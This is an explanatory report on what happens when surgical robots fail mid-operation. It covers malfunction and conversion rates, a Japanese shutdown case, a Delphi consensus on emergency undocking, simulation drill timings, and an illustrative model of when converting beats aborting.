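The order depends on the fault and the patient. If an instrument snaps, replacing it comes before any restart. If the patient is bleeding heavily, the surgeon may have no time for the first four options. A power cut also rules some of them out. The da Vinci Si has a backup battery, but Intuitive intends it only for removing the robot safely from the patient.

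Persisting with a damaged robot can be worse than converting. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, describe a chest operation in which an electronic part failed and caused an unrecoverable error. The surgeon had the camera worked by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that keeps the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. They also cite poor training and troubleshooting, so the surgeon's choice was only one of several causes.

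### A shutdown in Japan

Kizaki, Samejima and colleagues describe an unrecoverable robot shutdown at Saitama Medical Center in *Robot-Assisted Surgery Requiring an Intraoperative Transition to Laparoscopic Surgery* (August 2026). The patient was a 54-year-old woman with heavy bleeding and anaemia, caused by the lining of her womb growing into its muscle. Drugs and a hormonal device had not solved the problem, so she was having her womb removed with a da Vinci X robot. It was the surgeon's 40th robotic operation.

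Two of the robot's arms felt strange to the surgeon from the start. The team took out and replaced the instruments several times until the arms worked normally. The surgeon then removed the womb, ovaries and fallopian tubes, closed the top of the vagina and washed out the abdomen. While the surgeon was checking for bleeding near the left ovary's blood supply, the robot shut down and the console stopped responding.

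Staff called Intuitive and tried several times to restore the system. When this failed, the doctors discussed the options and decided to finish laparoscopically. One instrument was still gripping tissue, so they pressed the emergency stop and opened the instrument's jaws with the release kit. After checking that no other instrument was holding anything, they removed all the instruments, detached the arms and rolled the robot away. The laparoscopic operation began 26 minutes after the shutdown. The patient's vital signs had not changed.

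The surgeon moved to the patient's left side and reused three of the five ports. Their spacing felt unfamiliar because the team places ports differently for ordinary laparoscopy. One port, which an assistant had been using, was already in its usual laparoscopic position, and Kizaki and colleagues recommend planning for this. The surgeon repaired a 3 cm tear that a robotic grasper had caused in the outer layer of the rectum, then finished the operation, which lasted 202 minutes including the interruption.

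The patient lost little blood and went home without complications, and examinations after one and three months found nothing wrong. Intuitive later traced the shutdown to a communication error inside the console, which did not recur after the company replaced the faulty parts. Nobody found damage to the instruments, so the strange feeling at the start remains unexplained.

Kizaki and colleagues don't say how much of the 26 minutes the team spent trying to fix the robot and how much removing it. The team had time to attempt repairs because the patient was stable and the main part of the operation was over.

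The same delay could have been dangerous if the shutdown had come while a large vessel was bleeding. Kizaki and colleagues say that such a case would need a faster response, and that they aren't sure whether their own response was appropriate. The department has since begun regular simulation training and has not had to convert another robotic operation.

### How often do robots fail?

Kizaki and colleagues counted 53 malfunctions in the 678 robotic operations the hospital had performed by December 2022. Forty-seven involved instruments, three were system errors and three had other causes. Staff found 3 of the instrument failures before surgery, 15 during it and 29 afterwards. Nearly all the instrument failures were damaged cables. When staff found a failure before or during surgery, they replaced the instrument and carried on. The damage they found afterwards had not affected the operation.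 Staff also cleared two of the system errors and continued with the robot, but the third was the shutdown.

These figures support very different failure rates:

- All malfunctions: 53 of 678, or 7.8 percent
- Instrument failures and system errors during surgery: 18 of 678, or 2.7 percent
- Failures that ended robotic surgery: 1 of 678, or 0.15 percent

The last figure is the most relevant to conversion, but it is based on only one event in 678 operations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 120. Kizaki and colleagues cite a Canadian hospital's rate of 1.06 percent for unrecoverable errors, about seven times their own.

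Other hospitals' results vary just as widely. Alemzadeh and colleagues summarise earlier hospital series in which 0.4 to 8.0 percent of operations had a malfunction (average 3 percent) and 0.1 to 2.7 percent were converted because of one (average 0.9 percent). *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, a more recent review, gives a range of 0.4 to 4.6 percent for malfunctions. Some of the variation must come from what hospitals count, since a hospital that inspects every cable after surgery will record more malfunctions than one that notes only interruptions.

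The timing of the fault's discovery also matters. Before the first incision, staff can postpone the operation or choose another method with little physical harm to the patient. Once surgery is under way, a malfunction may force the surgeon to convert or even abort (Lavery, Thaly and colleagues, 2008, *Robotic Equipment Malfunction During Robotic Prostatectomy*). A single malfunction rate that combines faults found before and during surgery therefore overstates the danger to patients on the operating table.

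Operations usually go ahead even when the team finds a fault beforehand. In the US reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, teams found 1,019 malfunctions before surgery began. They postponed 20 of the affected operations and did 2 without the robot.

### Fourteen years of US reports

Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. They wrote software to extract what went wrong and what the surgical team did about it, then checked the results by hand. The table shows five kinds of malfunction. Some reports fall into more than one row, and some teams took more than one action.

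| Malfunction | Reports | Reports classed as injuries | Restarts | Conversions | Postponements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 23 | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or poor picture | 275 | 18 | 53 | 145 | 94 |
| Instrument moving without a command or not working | 1,078 | 52 | 31 | 93 | 21 |
| Broken or burnt piece falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Sparks or a damaged instrument cover | 1,111 | 193 | 2 | 18 | 0 |

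System errors and picture problems accounted for 7.4 percent of reports but 59 percent of conversions. Broken pieces and sparks rarely ended robotic surgery, but they were involved in many more injury reports than system errors and picture problems were, so a hospital that prepared only for shutdowns would miss much of the risk.

The study also counted 144 deaths, but few can be confidently blamed on the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 of the death reports. Half attributed the death to the ordinary risks of surgery, and nearly a third gave no usable cause.

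These reports can't provide a failure rate, because many failures are never reported. Hospital staff can report voluntarily, but manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 percent of the reports. Manufacturers must by law report serious injuries and deaths, but they can only report those they hear about. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower limits. The rates also depend on an estimate of the number of operations, taken from Intuitive's own figures.

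The reports work out to 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations, about a sixth of the average in the hospital series. They include 780 conversions in roughly 1.75 million operations, or 0.045 percent, a twentieth of the hospital average. Hospitals that publish a series may have had unusually many problems, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Intuitive's robots drew about 550 reports per 100,000 operations each year from 2004 to 2011, and about 1,000 in 2013. But in 2012 Intuitive changed how it reported events, mainly broken instrument cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery, which may have prompted more people to report problems. The robots could therefore have been equally reliable throughout. The data end in 2013, and hospitals have since bought newer models.

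### Why surgeons convert

Hospitals often publish a conversion rate, which is the share of robotic operations that the team finished by another method. Many conversions have nothing to do with a fault in the robot, so the rate doesn't measure the robot's reliability. The surgeon may convert because of heavy bleeding, organs stuck together by scar tissue, or too little progress.

*Transitioning to da Vinci Xi for colorectal cancer surgery* reports that surgeons converted 3 of 102 operations to open surgery, two because of bleeding and one because of scar tissue. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports 10 malfunctions in 295 operations with another robot, the Senhance. Surgeons converted only 3 of those operations, mostly because of difficult anatomy. In *Early clinical evaluation of the Hugo robotic-assisted surgery (RAS)*, three arms and a monitor failed, but surgeons didn't convert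 any operations.

Robot failures account for a larger share of conversions in other studies. *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery* reviews studies with six conversions, two of them caused by console malfunctions. Another two happened when a surgeon new to the robot was separating scar tissue in patients with severe endometriosis. *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* reports two conversions in 70 operations with the Versius robot, one for a device failure and one for a surgical complication.

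A conversion rate counts all conversions equally, even though they can be very different events. *Comparison of short-term surgical outcomes using da Vinci S, Si and Xi* reports three conversions during stomach cancer surgery. In two, the surgeons switched to laparoscopy after machine trouble, and the patients lost 30 and 85 ml of blood. In the third, the surgeon switched to open surgery after an injury to the portal vein, a large vessel that carries blood to the liver, and the patient lost 2,540 ml.

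Surgeons can also convert before there is an emergency. For chest surgery, the American College of Surgeons distinguishes emergency conversions, which respond to a complication such as major bleeding, from planned ones, which surgeons choose in advance because of the patient's anatomy or cancer. A surgeon who converts early out of caution may have a higher conversion rate than a colleague who keeps going despite difficulties with the same robot.

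It isn't always clear whether the robot is at fault. *A roadmap for robotic-assisted sigmoid resection in diverticular disease* describes two conversions in which the Senhance displayed a "limited motion" message. In one, the cause turned out to be a damaged arm, although the surgeons could see nothing wrong with it at the time. In the other, the patient was 151 cm tall, and the robot wasn't broken but could not reach the bowel at a workable angle, though one with a different design might have.

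In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* (Meneses, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), an interviewed nurse recalled another borderline case. A power cut stopped the robot, which then restarted successfully. The surgeon still converted to open surgery, worried that the robot might become unstable again.

Studies also define conversion differently, so *Robotic Colorectal Surgery*, a 2012 review of 41 studies, advises caution in comparing them. Across the reviewed studies, surgeons converted 1.8 percent of operations to open surgery and 0.83 percent to laparoscopy. About half the studies reported no conversions.

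Confusing the two kinds of rate can produce alarming figures. Kizaki and colleagues write that equipment failure forces a change of method in 8.7 percent of robotic operations, but the study they cite covers risk factors for conversion to open surgery and, judging by its title, was not limited to equipment failure. Their figure is nearly ten times the average rate of failure-related conversion in the hospital series, and about 60 times the rate at their own hospital.

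A low conversion rate can be equally misleading. In *Robotic versus laparoscopic rectal cancer surgery during institutional transition*, the odds of converting to open surgery were about 84 percent lower with a robot than with laparoscopy. If the robot caused the difference, that is a real advantage, because it suggests that surgeons can manage difficult anatomy without a large incision. But the robot could still break down fairly often, especially if surgeons then switched to laparoscopy, which doesn't count as conversion to open surgery.

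The overall conversion rate may barely change even when a robot becomes much less reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that surgeons convert 2 percent of operations because of the patient and 0.2 percent because of the robot. If the robot became twice as likely to fail, the overall rate would rise only from 2.2 to 2.4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 88,000 operations before it and 88,000 after. If they recorded the cause of each conversion, they could compare 0.2 percent with 0.4 percent instead, which would take about 12,000 operations in each group.

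## How quickly can a team remove the robot and reach the patient?

In cardiac arrest drills, trained teams usually get a surgical robot away from the patient in under a minute. When the patient is bleeding, removing the instruments can take more than three minutes, and the surgeon needs about two minutes to leave the console, scrub and reach the bedside. The team at Saitama took 26 minutes to switch to laparoscopy, but its patient was stable. If a large vessel is bleeding or the heart has stopped, the team has to do an emergency undocking, which some of its members may never have seen.

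### A procedure without an agreed order

Most published procedures for emergency undocking come from a single hospital and cover one kind of surgery. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 people from ten countries what a shared procedure should contain. In the first round of this Delphi study, the panellists described in their own words how they would undock a robot. In three further rounds, 40 to 42 of them voted separately on statements based on those answers, and the organisers reworded disputed statements between rounds. A statement passed if at least 80 percent of those who felt able to judge it voted yes. By July 2026, 37 statements had passed, nine of them unanimously.

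The panel distinguished controlled from uncontrolled undocking. In a controlled undocking, the team has time to follow a sequence of steps, for example because a robotic instrument is pressing on the bleeding vessel. In an uncontrolled one, the patient's life is in immediate danger and staff need access at once.

Both begin with the surgeon declaring the emergency aloud and saying whether all the arms or only certain ones should come off. The others repeat this back, stop anything non-essential, and say aloud which arm must stay, if any. A controlled undocking then goes roughly like this:

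1. The surgeon stops operating, even if the vessel is still bleeding.
2. Staff confirm aloud that the instruments for laparoscopic and open surgery are ready. The tools for opening locked jaws are within reach.
3. They straighten the robotic instruments, release them from the tissue and take them out, leaving the camera and any instrument that is controlling bleeding.
4. They detach the free arms from their ports, several at a time if enough trained people are there.
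5. Someone controls the bleeding by other means, and staff remove the last arm.
6. A member of the non-sterile staff drives the cart away, watching that it doesn't hit anything.
7. Someone at the bedside tells the surgeon that the team can reach the patient.

Meanwhile, the surgeon scrubs and the others prepare for conversion.

In an uncontrolled undocking, the team removes the instruments immediately, detaches the arms as fast as possible, and moves the cart away as soon as it is clear of the patient. Bedside staff should still wait for the surgeon's explicit instruction before pulling anything out. The anaesthetist leads the resuscitation. A suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon arrives, and the surgeon may use a quick antiseptic instead of scrubbing fully.

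Ryan and colleagues arranged the 37 statements into this sequence after the final round, without a panel vote on the order. They acknowledge that other sequences would fit the same statements, plan a separate round on the order, and advise hospitals not to adopt the procedure until someone has tested it.

The panel also had no members who gave their main role as scrub nurse or circulating nurse (the non-sterile nurse who fetches equipment), although circulating staff are supposed to drive the cart away. Forty-four of the 52 panellists were console surgeons or first assistants, and two were anaesthetists. Seventeen panellists had never experienced an emergency undocking. The panel's agreement shows what experienced robotic staff think should happen, but there is no evidence yet that their recommendations work.

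### The arm that holds the vessel

When a vessel tears, a robotic instrument may be the only thing within reach that can press on it. A panel of 21 chest surgeons agreed that pressing on the tear should be the initial response (Reddington, Schumacher and colleagues, *Recommendations for Emergency Robotic Thoracic Conversions and Intraoperative Resuscitation*, 2025). If the team then removed that arm along with the others, the bleeding would start again before anyone could reach the vessel by hand. All 40 voters in the final round of the 2026 study therefore agreed that the arm should stay in place until someone has controlled the bleeding another way, either with a laparoscopic instrument or directly through an open incision.

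Only two thirds of the panel accepted an earlier version that required the team to insert a new laparoscopic port first. Some pointed out that a laparoscopic instrument can go through an existing robotic port once the arm is detached. Others said that in practice the arm usually stays attached until the surgeon has opened the patient. A procedure that covered only the laparoscopic route would not help them.

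Shehata, Watkins and Servais (2025), in *Emergency Conversion Preparedness Is Paramount in Robotic Thoracic Surgery*, describe how their hospital in Massachusetts does this in chest operations. While the surgeon presses on the vessel with the robot, the assistant makes a small incision between the ribs, at a place the team marked beforehand, and pushes a sponge on a stick against the bleeding point. The surgeon can then leave the console and scrub. The team undocks the robot and lengthens the incision only after that. The camera stays in until the chest is open so the team can see whether the pressure is in the right place. If there is no qualified assistant, the surgeon leaves one robotic arm pressing on the vessel and makes the incision personally.

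If one arm has to stay in place, the whole machine often does too. In *Standardising robotic system setup*, Shakir, Lingam and colleagues (2025) say that staff can't drive the da Vinci Xi's cart away while any arm is still docked. They suggest holding the vessel with an outer arm, ideally on the same side as the cart, to give the surgical team room to work. Hugo's arms stand on separate carts, so staff can wheel away the ones that aren't holding the vessel. Twelve of the 37 statements similarly depend on the robot's design, and Ryan and colleagues say the manufacturer's instructions should take precedence over them.

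### What else the panel disputed

Only 71 percent agreed that staff should detach the arms one at a time. Those who objected said that several trained people can detach them at the same time just as safely, and that the best order depends on which arm is controlling the bleeding. When the statement was revised to allow simultaneous detachment if there were enough trained staff, 97.5 percent agreed.

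The panel agreed less on when the surgeon should stop operating. The first wording was "after obtaining control", and 85 percent accepted it. Ryan and colleagues replaced it anyway, because some panellists took it to mean the surgeon should carry on until the bleeding stopped, which may be impossible from the console. Under the new wording, the surgeon should stop once the team has decided to undock. Seven of 41 voters rejected this version, which gave it the lowest agreement of all 37 statements.

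Some panellists disliked the terms "controlled" and "uncontrolled" because they thought undocking should be systematic however urgent it is. Several worried that the original definition of an uncontrolled undocking, under which the standard sequence might not be possible, would encourage unsafe improvisation. Under the revised definition, staff should follow basic instrument safety steps where they can.

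Ryan and colleagues postponed three statements on how to divide work between the bedside assistant and the scrub nurse. The statements had passed the threshold, but panellists objected to fixing people's tasks according to where they stand.

### Drills for cardiac arrest

When a patient's heart stops, somebody has to start chest compressions, and the robot may be in the way. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues timed this at a university hospital in Dresden for *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (2026). Six teams of six people did the drill three times each, three teams with a da Vinci Xi and three with a Hugo. The drills took place in real operating rooms with the lights off, as in a normal operation. A resuscitation mannequin and a plastic model of the abdomen lay under the surgical drapes, with the robot docked to the model and the table tilted 45 degrees head down. After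 four or five minutes, the monitor showed ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps no blood.

The teams learned about the first drill only as they entered the room. They then discussed it, received a flowchart and repeated the drill the same day. The third drill came unannounced three to five months later, when some team members had changed.

| Average time (seconds) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
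|---|---|---|---|
| From cardiac arrest to start of undocking | 18.5 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Undocking itself | 29.7 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| From cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58.2 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| From cardiac arrest to first electric shock | 102.2 | 91.3 | 72.8 |

The teams began compressions 26 seconds sooner in the third round than in the first, but they didn't undock any faster. They saved about 11 seconds by starting to undock earlier, and the rest by starting compressions sooner relative to the end of undocking. In the first round, compressions began on average about 10 seconds after the robot was off. In the third, they began about 8 seconds before it was off, because all three Hugo teams started while up to two arms were still attached.

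In those runs, staff had already taken out all the instruments. Hübler and colleagues still recommend that teams finish undocking first, because checking that the robot is gone is easier than checking that no instrument is left inside the patient. So part of the improvement came from a shortcut they don't want in the protocol. The study also had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from repeating the drill or from a few more months' work with the robots.

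Undocking took 20.8 seconds on average with the da Vinci and 41.0 with the Hugo. But the time to chest compressions was 48.0 seconds with the da Vinci and 43.2 with the Hugo, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.6). One reason the da Vinci's faster undocking didn't lead to earlier compressions is that, with the Hugo, the scrub nurse removed three arms and the assistant only one, which left the assistant free to start compressions. In one da Vinci run, 44 seconds passed between the end of undocking and the first compression. With only nine runs per robot and times that varied this much, the study would miss a true difference of 20 seconds about half the time.

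The same staff had previously taken 4.0 minutes to undock a da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock a Hugo from real patients, when they had no reason to hurry.

Other hospitals have recorded similar improvements. In *Development of a high fidelity, multidisciplinary, crisis simulation model* (Patki, Nathan and colleagues, 2023), training cut the time to compressions from 101 to 48 seconds and the time to undock from 86 to 25 seconds. The improvement lasted for at least six months. In *Simulated life-threatening emergency during robot-assisted surgery* (Huser, Müller and colleagues, 2014), six teams did a drill twice, seven weeks apart, and the time to restore a stable circulation fell from 417 to 224 seconds. In the first drill, some staff pulled the ports out of the patient but left them attached to the robot, so the robot couldn't be moved. Shakir and colleagues warn of the same problem on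 the da Vinci Xi.

Wang, Khanmammadova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 urologists for *The preparedness of urologists to manage cardiopulmonary arrest during robot-assisted surgery*. Of these, 39 had no training in handling a cardiac arrest during robotic surgery, and 40 knew of no protocol for it where they worked. The researchers recruited through social media and conferences, so the true proportions could be quite different.

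### Drills for conversion

The team can start chest compressions once the chest is clear, but to stop a major bleed, they may also have to open the patient and get the surgeon to the table.

Zattoni, Guttilla and colleagues (2015), in *The value of open conversion simulations during robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, had one team of two surgeons, an anaesthetist and three nurses practise 20 emergency conversions to open surgery. They took 131 seconds on average. The researchers filmed each run and recorded what went wrong:

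| Error | Share of the 20 simulations |
|---|---|
| Staff did not follow a clear sequence of tasks | 70% |
| Staff moved the robot wrongly | 50% |
| Someone or something lost sterility | 50% |
| People or equipment got in each other's way | 40% |
| Communication failed | 25% |
| Nobody led clearly | 25% |
| Someone dropped a surgical device | 25% |

The most common error concerned the order of tasks, which the Delphi panel has yet to settle. The team responded by defining roles, strengthening leadership, teaching staff more about the procedure and rearranging the room. By the last simulation it made no errors and took 55.2 percent less time than at the start. According to a review by Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues (2024), *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, slower conversions also had more errors. The errors may not have caused the delays, since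 practice would reduce both. Because a single team did all 20 simulations, the study doesn't show how much most teams would improve.

Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, tested 21 gynaecological surgeons and trainees individually, with stand-ins who played the rest of the team and followed the surgeon's orders. The average time from recognising the need to undock to opening the abdomen fell from 139 seconds before training to 89 seconds after it, but the median number of critical actions completed rose only from four to five out of seven. The participants knew that speed mattered, and the only grader knew which runs came after training. Most of the senior surgeons said afterwards that they would have told the assistant to open the abdomen sooner if the assistant had been a trainee doctor.

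*Emergent robotic surgery conversions* (Bludevich, Dickson and colleagues, 2024) describes more realistic chest drills. The surgeon cut the main artery to the lung in a model containing a pig's heart and lungs, with fluid pumped through them. Two teams had no training beforehand, two practised in a simulation centre, and two had an hour-long video session. The four trained teams also had checklists in the room.

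Trained teams completed 99 percent of 25 critical steps, compared with 90 percent for the untrained teams (p = 0.08). Both untrained teams failed to discuss a plan for undocking. One of them also let go of the bleeding artery while removing instruments, didn't repeat instructions back, and got in the surgeons' way while putting the robot's arms away. One trained team failed to recognise a heart rhythm that needed an electric shock. The comparison is weak because only three surgeons took part and each led two teams with the same kind of preparation, so differences in the surgeons' skill could be mistaken for an effect of training.

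In these drills, removing all the instruments took 216 seconds on average and was the longest of the three timed tasks for five of the six teams. The sixth team needed only 89 seconds, but this was the team that let go of the artery, and it took 214 seconds to undock the arms. The other five averaged 42 seconds for undocking, and the average for all six was 71. After the decision to convert, surgeons took between 90 and 193 seconds to reach the bedside scrubbed, with an average of 132. Training didn't clearly shorten any of these times.

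In an earlier paper on chest-surgery drills, *Use of In-Situ Simulation Based Clinical Systems Test* (2022), the drills also served to identify hazards in the operating room. Six teams found 28 hazards, nine of them high priority.

### How much blood a delay could cost

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a patient is losing 500 ml of blood a minute and nobody is pressing on the vessel:

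blood lost = 500 ml × time in seconds / 60

| Interval, timed in drills | Time | Blood lost |
|---|---|---|
| Undocking a da Vinci Xi | 20.8 s | 173 ml |
| Undocking a Hugo | 41.0 s | 342 ml |
| Recognising the need to undock to opening the abdomen, after training | 89 s | 742 ml |
| Decision to convert to surgeon at the bedside | 132 s | 1,100 ml |
| Recognising the need to undock to opening the abdomen, before training | 139 s | 1,158 ml |

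The patient would lose the 173 or 342 ml before anyone made an incision. The difference between the two robots is 169 ml, while waiting for the surgeon would lead to a loss of over a litre, about a fifth of an average adult's blood. A hospital that wants to reduce blood loss may therefore gain more from training an assistant to open the patient than from buying a robot that undocks faster. Keeping pressure on the vessel may help even more, since it could bring the loss close to zero however long undocking takes.

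Real bleeding isn't steady, and the undocking times come from cardiac arrest drills without simulated bleeding. But the assumed bleeding rate is not extreme for a drill. In *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery*, Cubillos, Rappold and colleagues (2021) tested five teams on a simulated severe bleed and an unrecoverable robot fault at the same time. After training, recorded errors fell from 38 to 17, the teams undocked 40 seconds faster, and the model lost 500 ml less. If the faster undocking explained the whole difference in blood loss, the model would have been bleeding at 750 ml a minute.

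### Why this takes longer than a driver's takeover

A driver takes over alone in about three seconds, but an operating team has to coordinate about six people, change tools and get the surgeon across the room to the patient.

Takeover time is also less informative for a team. A console surgeon might press on a torn vessel within two or three seconds, which counts as a first deliberate control action, but staff could be unable to reach the patient for another two minutes. The time until they can reach the patient is a more useful measure.

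Team members can work in parallel, so the slowest chain of tasks determines how long they take to reach the patient. In the chest drills, the longest task was usually removing the instruments. In other emergencies it may be the circulating nurse's work. For *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, Krog, Spanager and colleagues (2025) recorded six Danish teams discussing a drill with massive bleeding. The teams agreed that the circulating nurse was especially busy, fetching instruments, helping the surgeon into a gown and moving the robot. One console surgeon was frustrated that she couldn't help because the robot still took up the space at the bedside.

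Team members also need a shared understanding of the situation. In the Danish drills, one console surgeon asked whether everyone agreed that they would soon have to convert, and nobody answered. A nurse on that team said he was so absorbed in his own task that he forgot to reply. Two anaesthetists didn't believe the surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped, because blood can collect outside the camera's view.

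Leading the team is harder too. Forty-two of the 52 Delphi panellists wanted the console surgeon to lead an emergency undocking, but this surgeon has to leave the console and scrub halfway through. The panel didn't settle who should coordinate in the meantime. Hospitals could decide this before each operation, but in the consensus on setting up the da Vinci Xi, only 47 percent thought it essential to assign undocking roles in the team briefing.

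Less experienced staff in Denmark said that their wall flowchart helped but also slowed them down, because they went through everyone else's tasks in their heads before starting their own. Showing each person only their own tasks might avoid this delay.

### From drills to patients

Drills measure how fast a team works and how many steps it misses, but nobody has shown how much either affects survival. Hübler and colleagues cite hospital data in which 17.1 percent of patients survived when resuscitation began within two minutes, compared with 14.7 percent when it began later. All 18 of their runs met the two-minute limit, including those before any training, so the hospital data can't show whether cutting the time from 58 to 32 seconds would save lives.

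A drill on a mannequin also can't show every injury that haste might cause. A team that drags a closed grasper out of a plastic abdomen may record an excellent time, but doing the same in a patient could tear the bowel. This is a reason to score errors as well as speed, as it is with drivers who swerve before looking. Staff in a drill also know that nobody will die, and the hospital has usually made sure enough of them are there. An emergency at night may involve fewer people, some of whom have never worked together.

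In records of real operations, Shehata and colleagues report that emergency conversion in chest surgery is associated with more bleeding and complications, but not with more deaths if the team is prompt and effective. Bludevich and colleagues cite a national database in which conversion was associated with higher mortality. Neither comparison shows what faster undocking would have changed, because patients whose surgeons convert often already have a serious injury or difficult anatomy.

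Ryan and colleagues propose two further studies. In the first, about 56 complete teams would face three simulated emergencies, half using the new procedure and half their hospital's usual practice. That should be enough to detect a difference of 45 seconds in the time to reach the patient. In the second, 20 hospitals would record every emergency undocking over two years, during which they would perform about 16,000 operations. Nobody knows how common these events are. The hospitals would see 16 if the rate is one in 1,000 operations, or 160 if it is one in 100. In either case, the researchers could learn where teams depart from the procedure and which equipment fails, but they expect that showing a benefit to patients would take an international collaboration.

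## When is converting better than aborting?

Once staff can reach the patient, the surgeon has to decide whether to convert, which means finishing the operation another way, or abort. Converting is usually better if the surgeon has already done something the patient can't be left with, such as cutting the bowel in two. Before that, aborting may do less harm.

In an operation for bowel cancer, the surgeon frees the diseased stretch of bowel from the tissue around it, closes the arteries that feed it, cuts it out and joins the remaining ends. If the robot fails while the surgeon is still freeing the bowel, the team can usually remove the instruments, close the small cuts and try again another day. But once the surgeon has closed the arteries, the bowel they fed will die if left in the body, and once the bowel is cut, its contents can leak into the abdomen. If the robot locks at that stage and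 nobody finishes the operation, the patient is worse off than before.

Before each take-off, pilots calculate a similar point of no return, called the decision speed. If an engine fails above that speed, they take off anyway, because the remaining runway is too short to stop on.

Past this point, the fallback has to finish the task or bring it to a stable state. A patient can't live with an open end of bowel inside the abdomen, so a surgeon who has cut the bowel has to either join the ends or bring the upper end out through the skin as a stoma, an opening that empties into a bag. If she makes a stoma, she can often rejoin the bowel months later. The team can't make a stoma with a locked robot, so they have to convert even to stop safely.

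### A model of the choice

The model below is an original illustration, not an established clinical tool, and its numbers are invented. For each option:

expected harm = (harm per minute while the problem is uncontrolled × minutes until the option controls it) + harm of the state it leaves behind

Suppose a surgical robot has failed permanently, and the team can abort, convert to laparoscopy or convert to open surgery. Laparoscopy takes 10 minutes to bring the problem under control and leaves the patient with 2 points of harm. Open surgery takes 3 minutes but leaves 6 points, mostly from the larger wound. Aborting before the first incision leaves 1 point, for a wasted anaesthetic and a delay. Aborting with an organ partly detached takes 10 minutes and leaves 30 points. The points measure only relative harm.

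| Moment of failure | Harm per minute | Abort | Convert to laparoscopy | Convert to open surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first incision | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Organ partly detached, patient stable | 0.1 | 1 + 30 = 31 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.3 + 6 = 6.3 |
| Major bleeding | 5 | Rises until the patient dies | 50 + 2 = 52 | 15 + 6 = 21 |

With these numbers, the team should abort before the first incision, convert to laparoscopy if the patient is stable, and open the patient if there is major bleeding. If *h* is the harm per minute, open surgery becomes better than laparoscopy when:

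3*h* + 6 < 10*h* + 2

This gives *h* > 4/7, or about 0.57 points a minute. The stable patient's rate is far below that and the bleeding patient's is far above it, so the surgeon wouldn't need a precise estimate of *h*.

Pressing on the vessel makes more difference than choosing between laparoscopy and open surgery. If an assistant pressed on it with an instrument and cut the harm from 5 points a minute to 0.5, the total harm would be 7 points with laparoscopy and 7.5 with open surgery, compared with 52 and 21 without the pressure.

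The harm that each option leaves behind depends on the patient and the surgeon. If the patient has a blocked bowel, a delay could do far more than 1 point of harm, and aborting would be wrong even before the first incision. For a surgeon with little practice in laparoscopy, the 2 points of harm might be 8, and open surgery would be better even in a stable patient. The model also assumes a constant harm per minute, but people tolerate losing their first half litre of blood much better than their fourth, so it probably understates the danger of slow options when bleeding is heavy.

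### Planned and emergency conversions

To test directly whether converting is better than aborting, researchers would need to compare patients whose surgeons converted with similar patients whose surgeons aborted at the same stage. None of the outcome studies described here does this, and it would be unethical to randomly assign patients to be left with a half-detached organ.

Some studies compare converted operations with operations that surgeons completed as planned, which makes conversion look bad. Surgeons tend to convert the harder operations, so the two groups would probably have fared differently anyway. In *An artificial intelligence-designed predictive calculator of conversion*, which covers more than 26,000 operations for colon cancer, 2.8 percent of patients died within 30 days of a converted operation, compared with 1.4 percent after an operation without conversion.

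Comparing conversions with operations that were open from the start is more useful, because it shows what patients lose when a surgeon switches methods partway through. *Conversion in Minimally Invasive Liver Surgery* (Pilz da Cunha, Aghayan and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,548 laparoscopic and robotic liver operations at 34 centres, of which surgeons converted 719 to open surgery. The paper classes a conversion as an emergency if the surgeon had to deal with a life-threatening condition or a serious complication and couldn't do so by the original method, and as elective if the patient was stable, for example when the surgeon was making no progress or the equipment had failed. It then compares each group with planned open operations, matched on characteristics such as the patient's age, liver disease and the extent of the surgery.

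| Outcome | Emergency conversion | Matched open surgery | Elective conversion | Matched open surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of patients | 225 | 225 | 471 | 471 |
| Median blood loss | 800 ml | 300 ml | 400 ml | 360 ml |
| Needed a transfusion during surgery | 49.7% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 18.9% |
| Severe complications | 21.4% | 9.0% | 12.4% | 12.7% |
| Died in hospital or within 90 days | 5.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.4% |

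Elective conversions took about 40 minutes longer than planned open surgery, and surgeons more often had to clamp the liver's blood supply temporarily. Otherwise the patients did about as well. This fits the model's stable case, where changing method adds time but does little other harm.

The much worse outcomes after emergency conversions don't show that converting harms patients. Surgeons made 222 of the 226 emergency conversions because of bleeding, and a torn vessel harms the patient whatever the surgeon does next. This is confounding, in which a third factor (here the bleeding) makes both the conversion and the bad outcome more likely. Matching patients on their condition before surgery can't remove it, because the bleeding starts during the operation. A fairer study would compare patients with similar bleeding whose surgeons converted at once with those whose surgeons waited or never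 converted.

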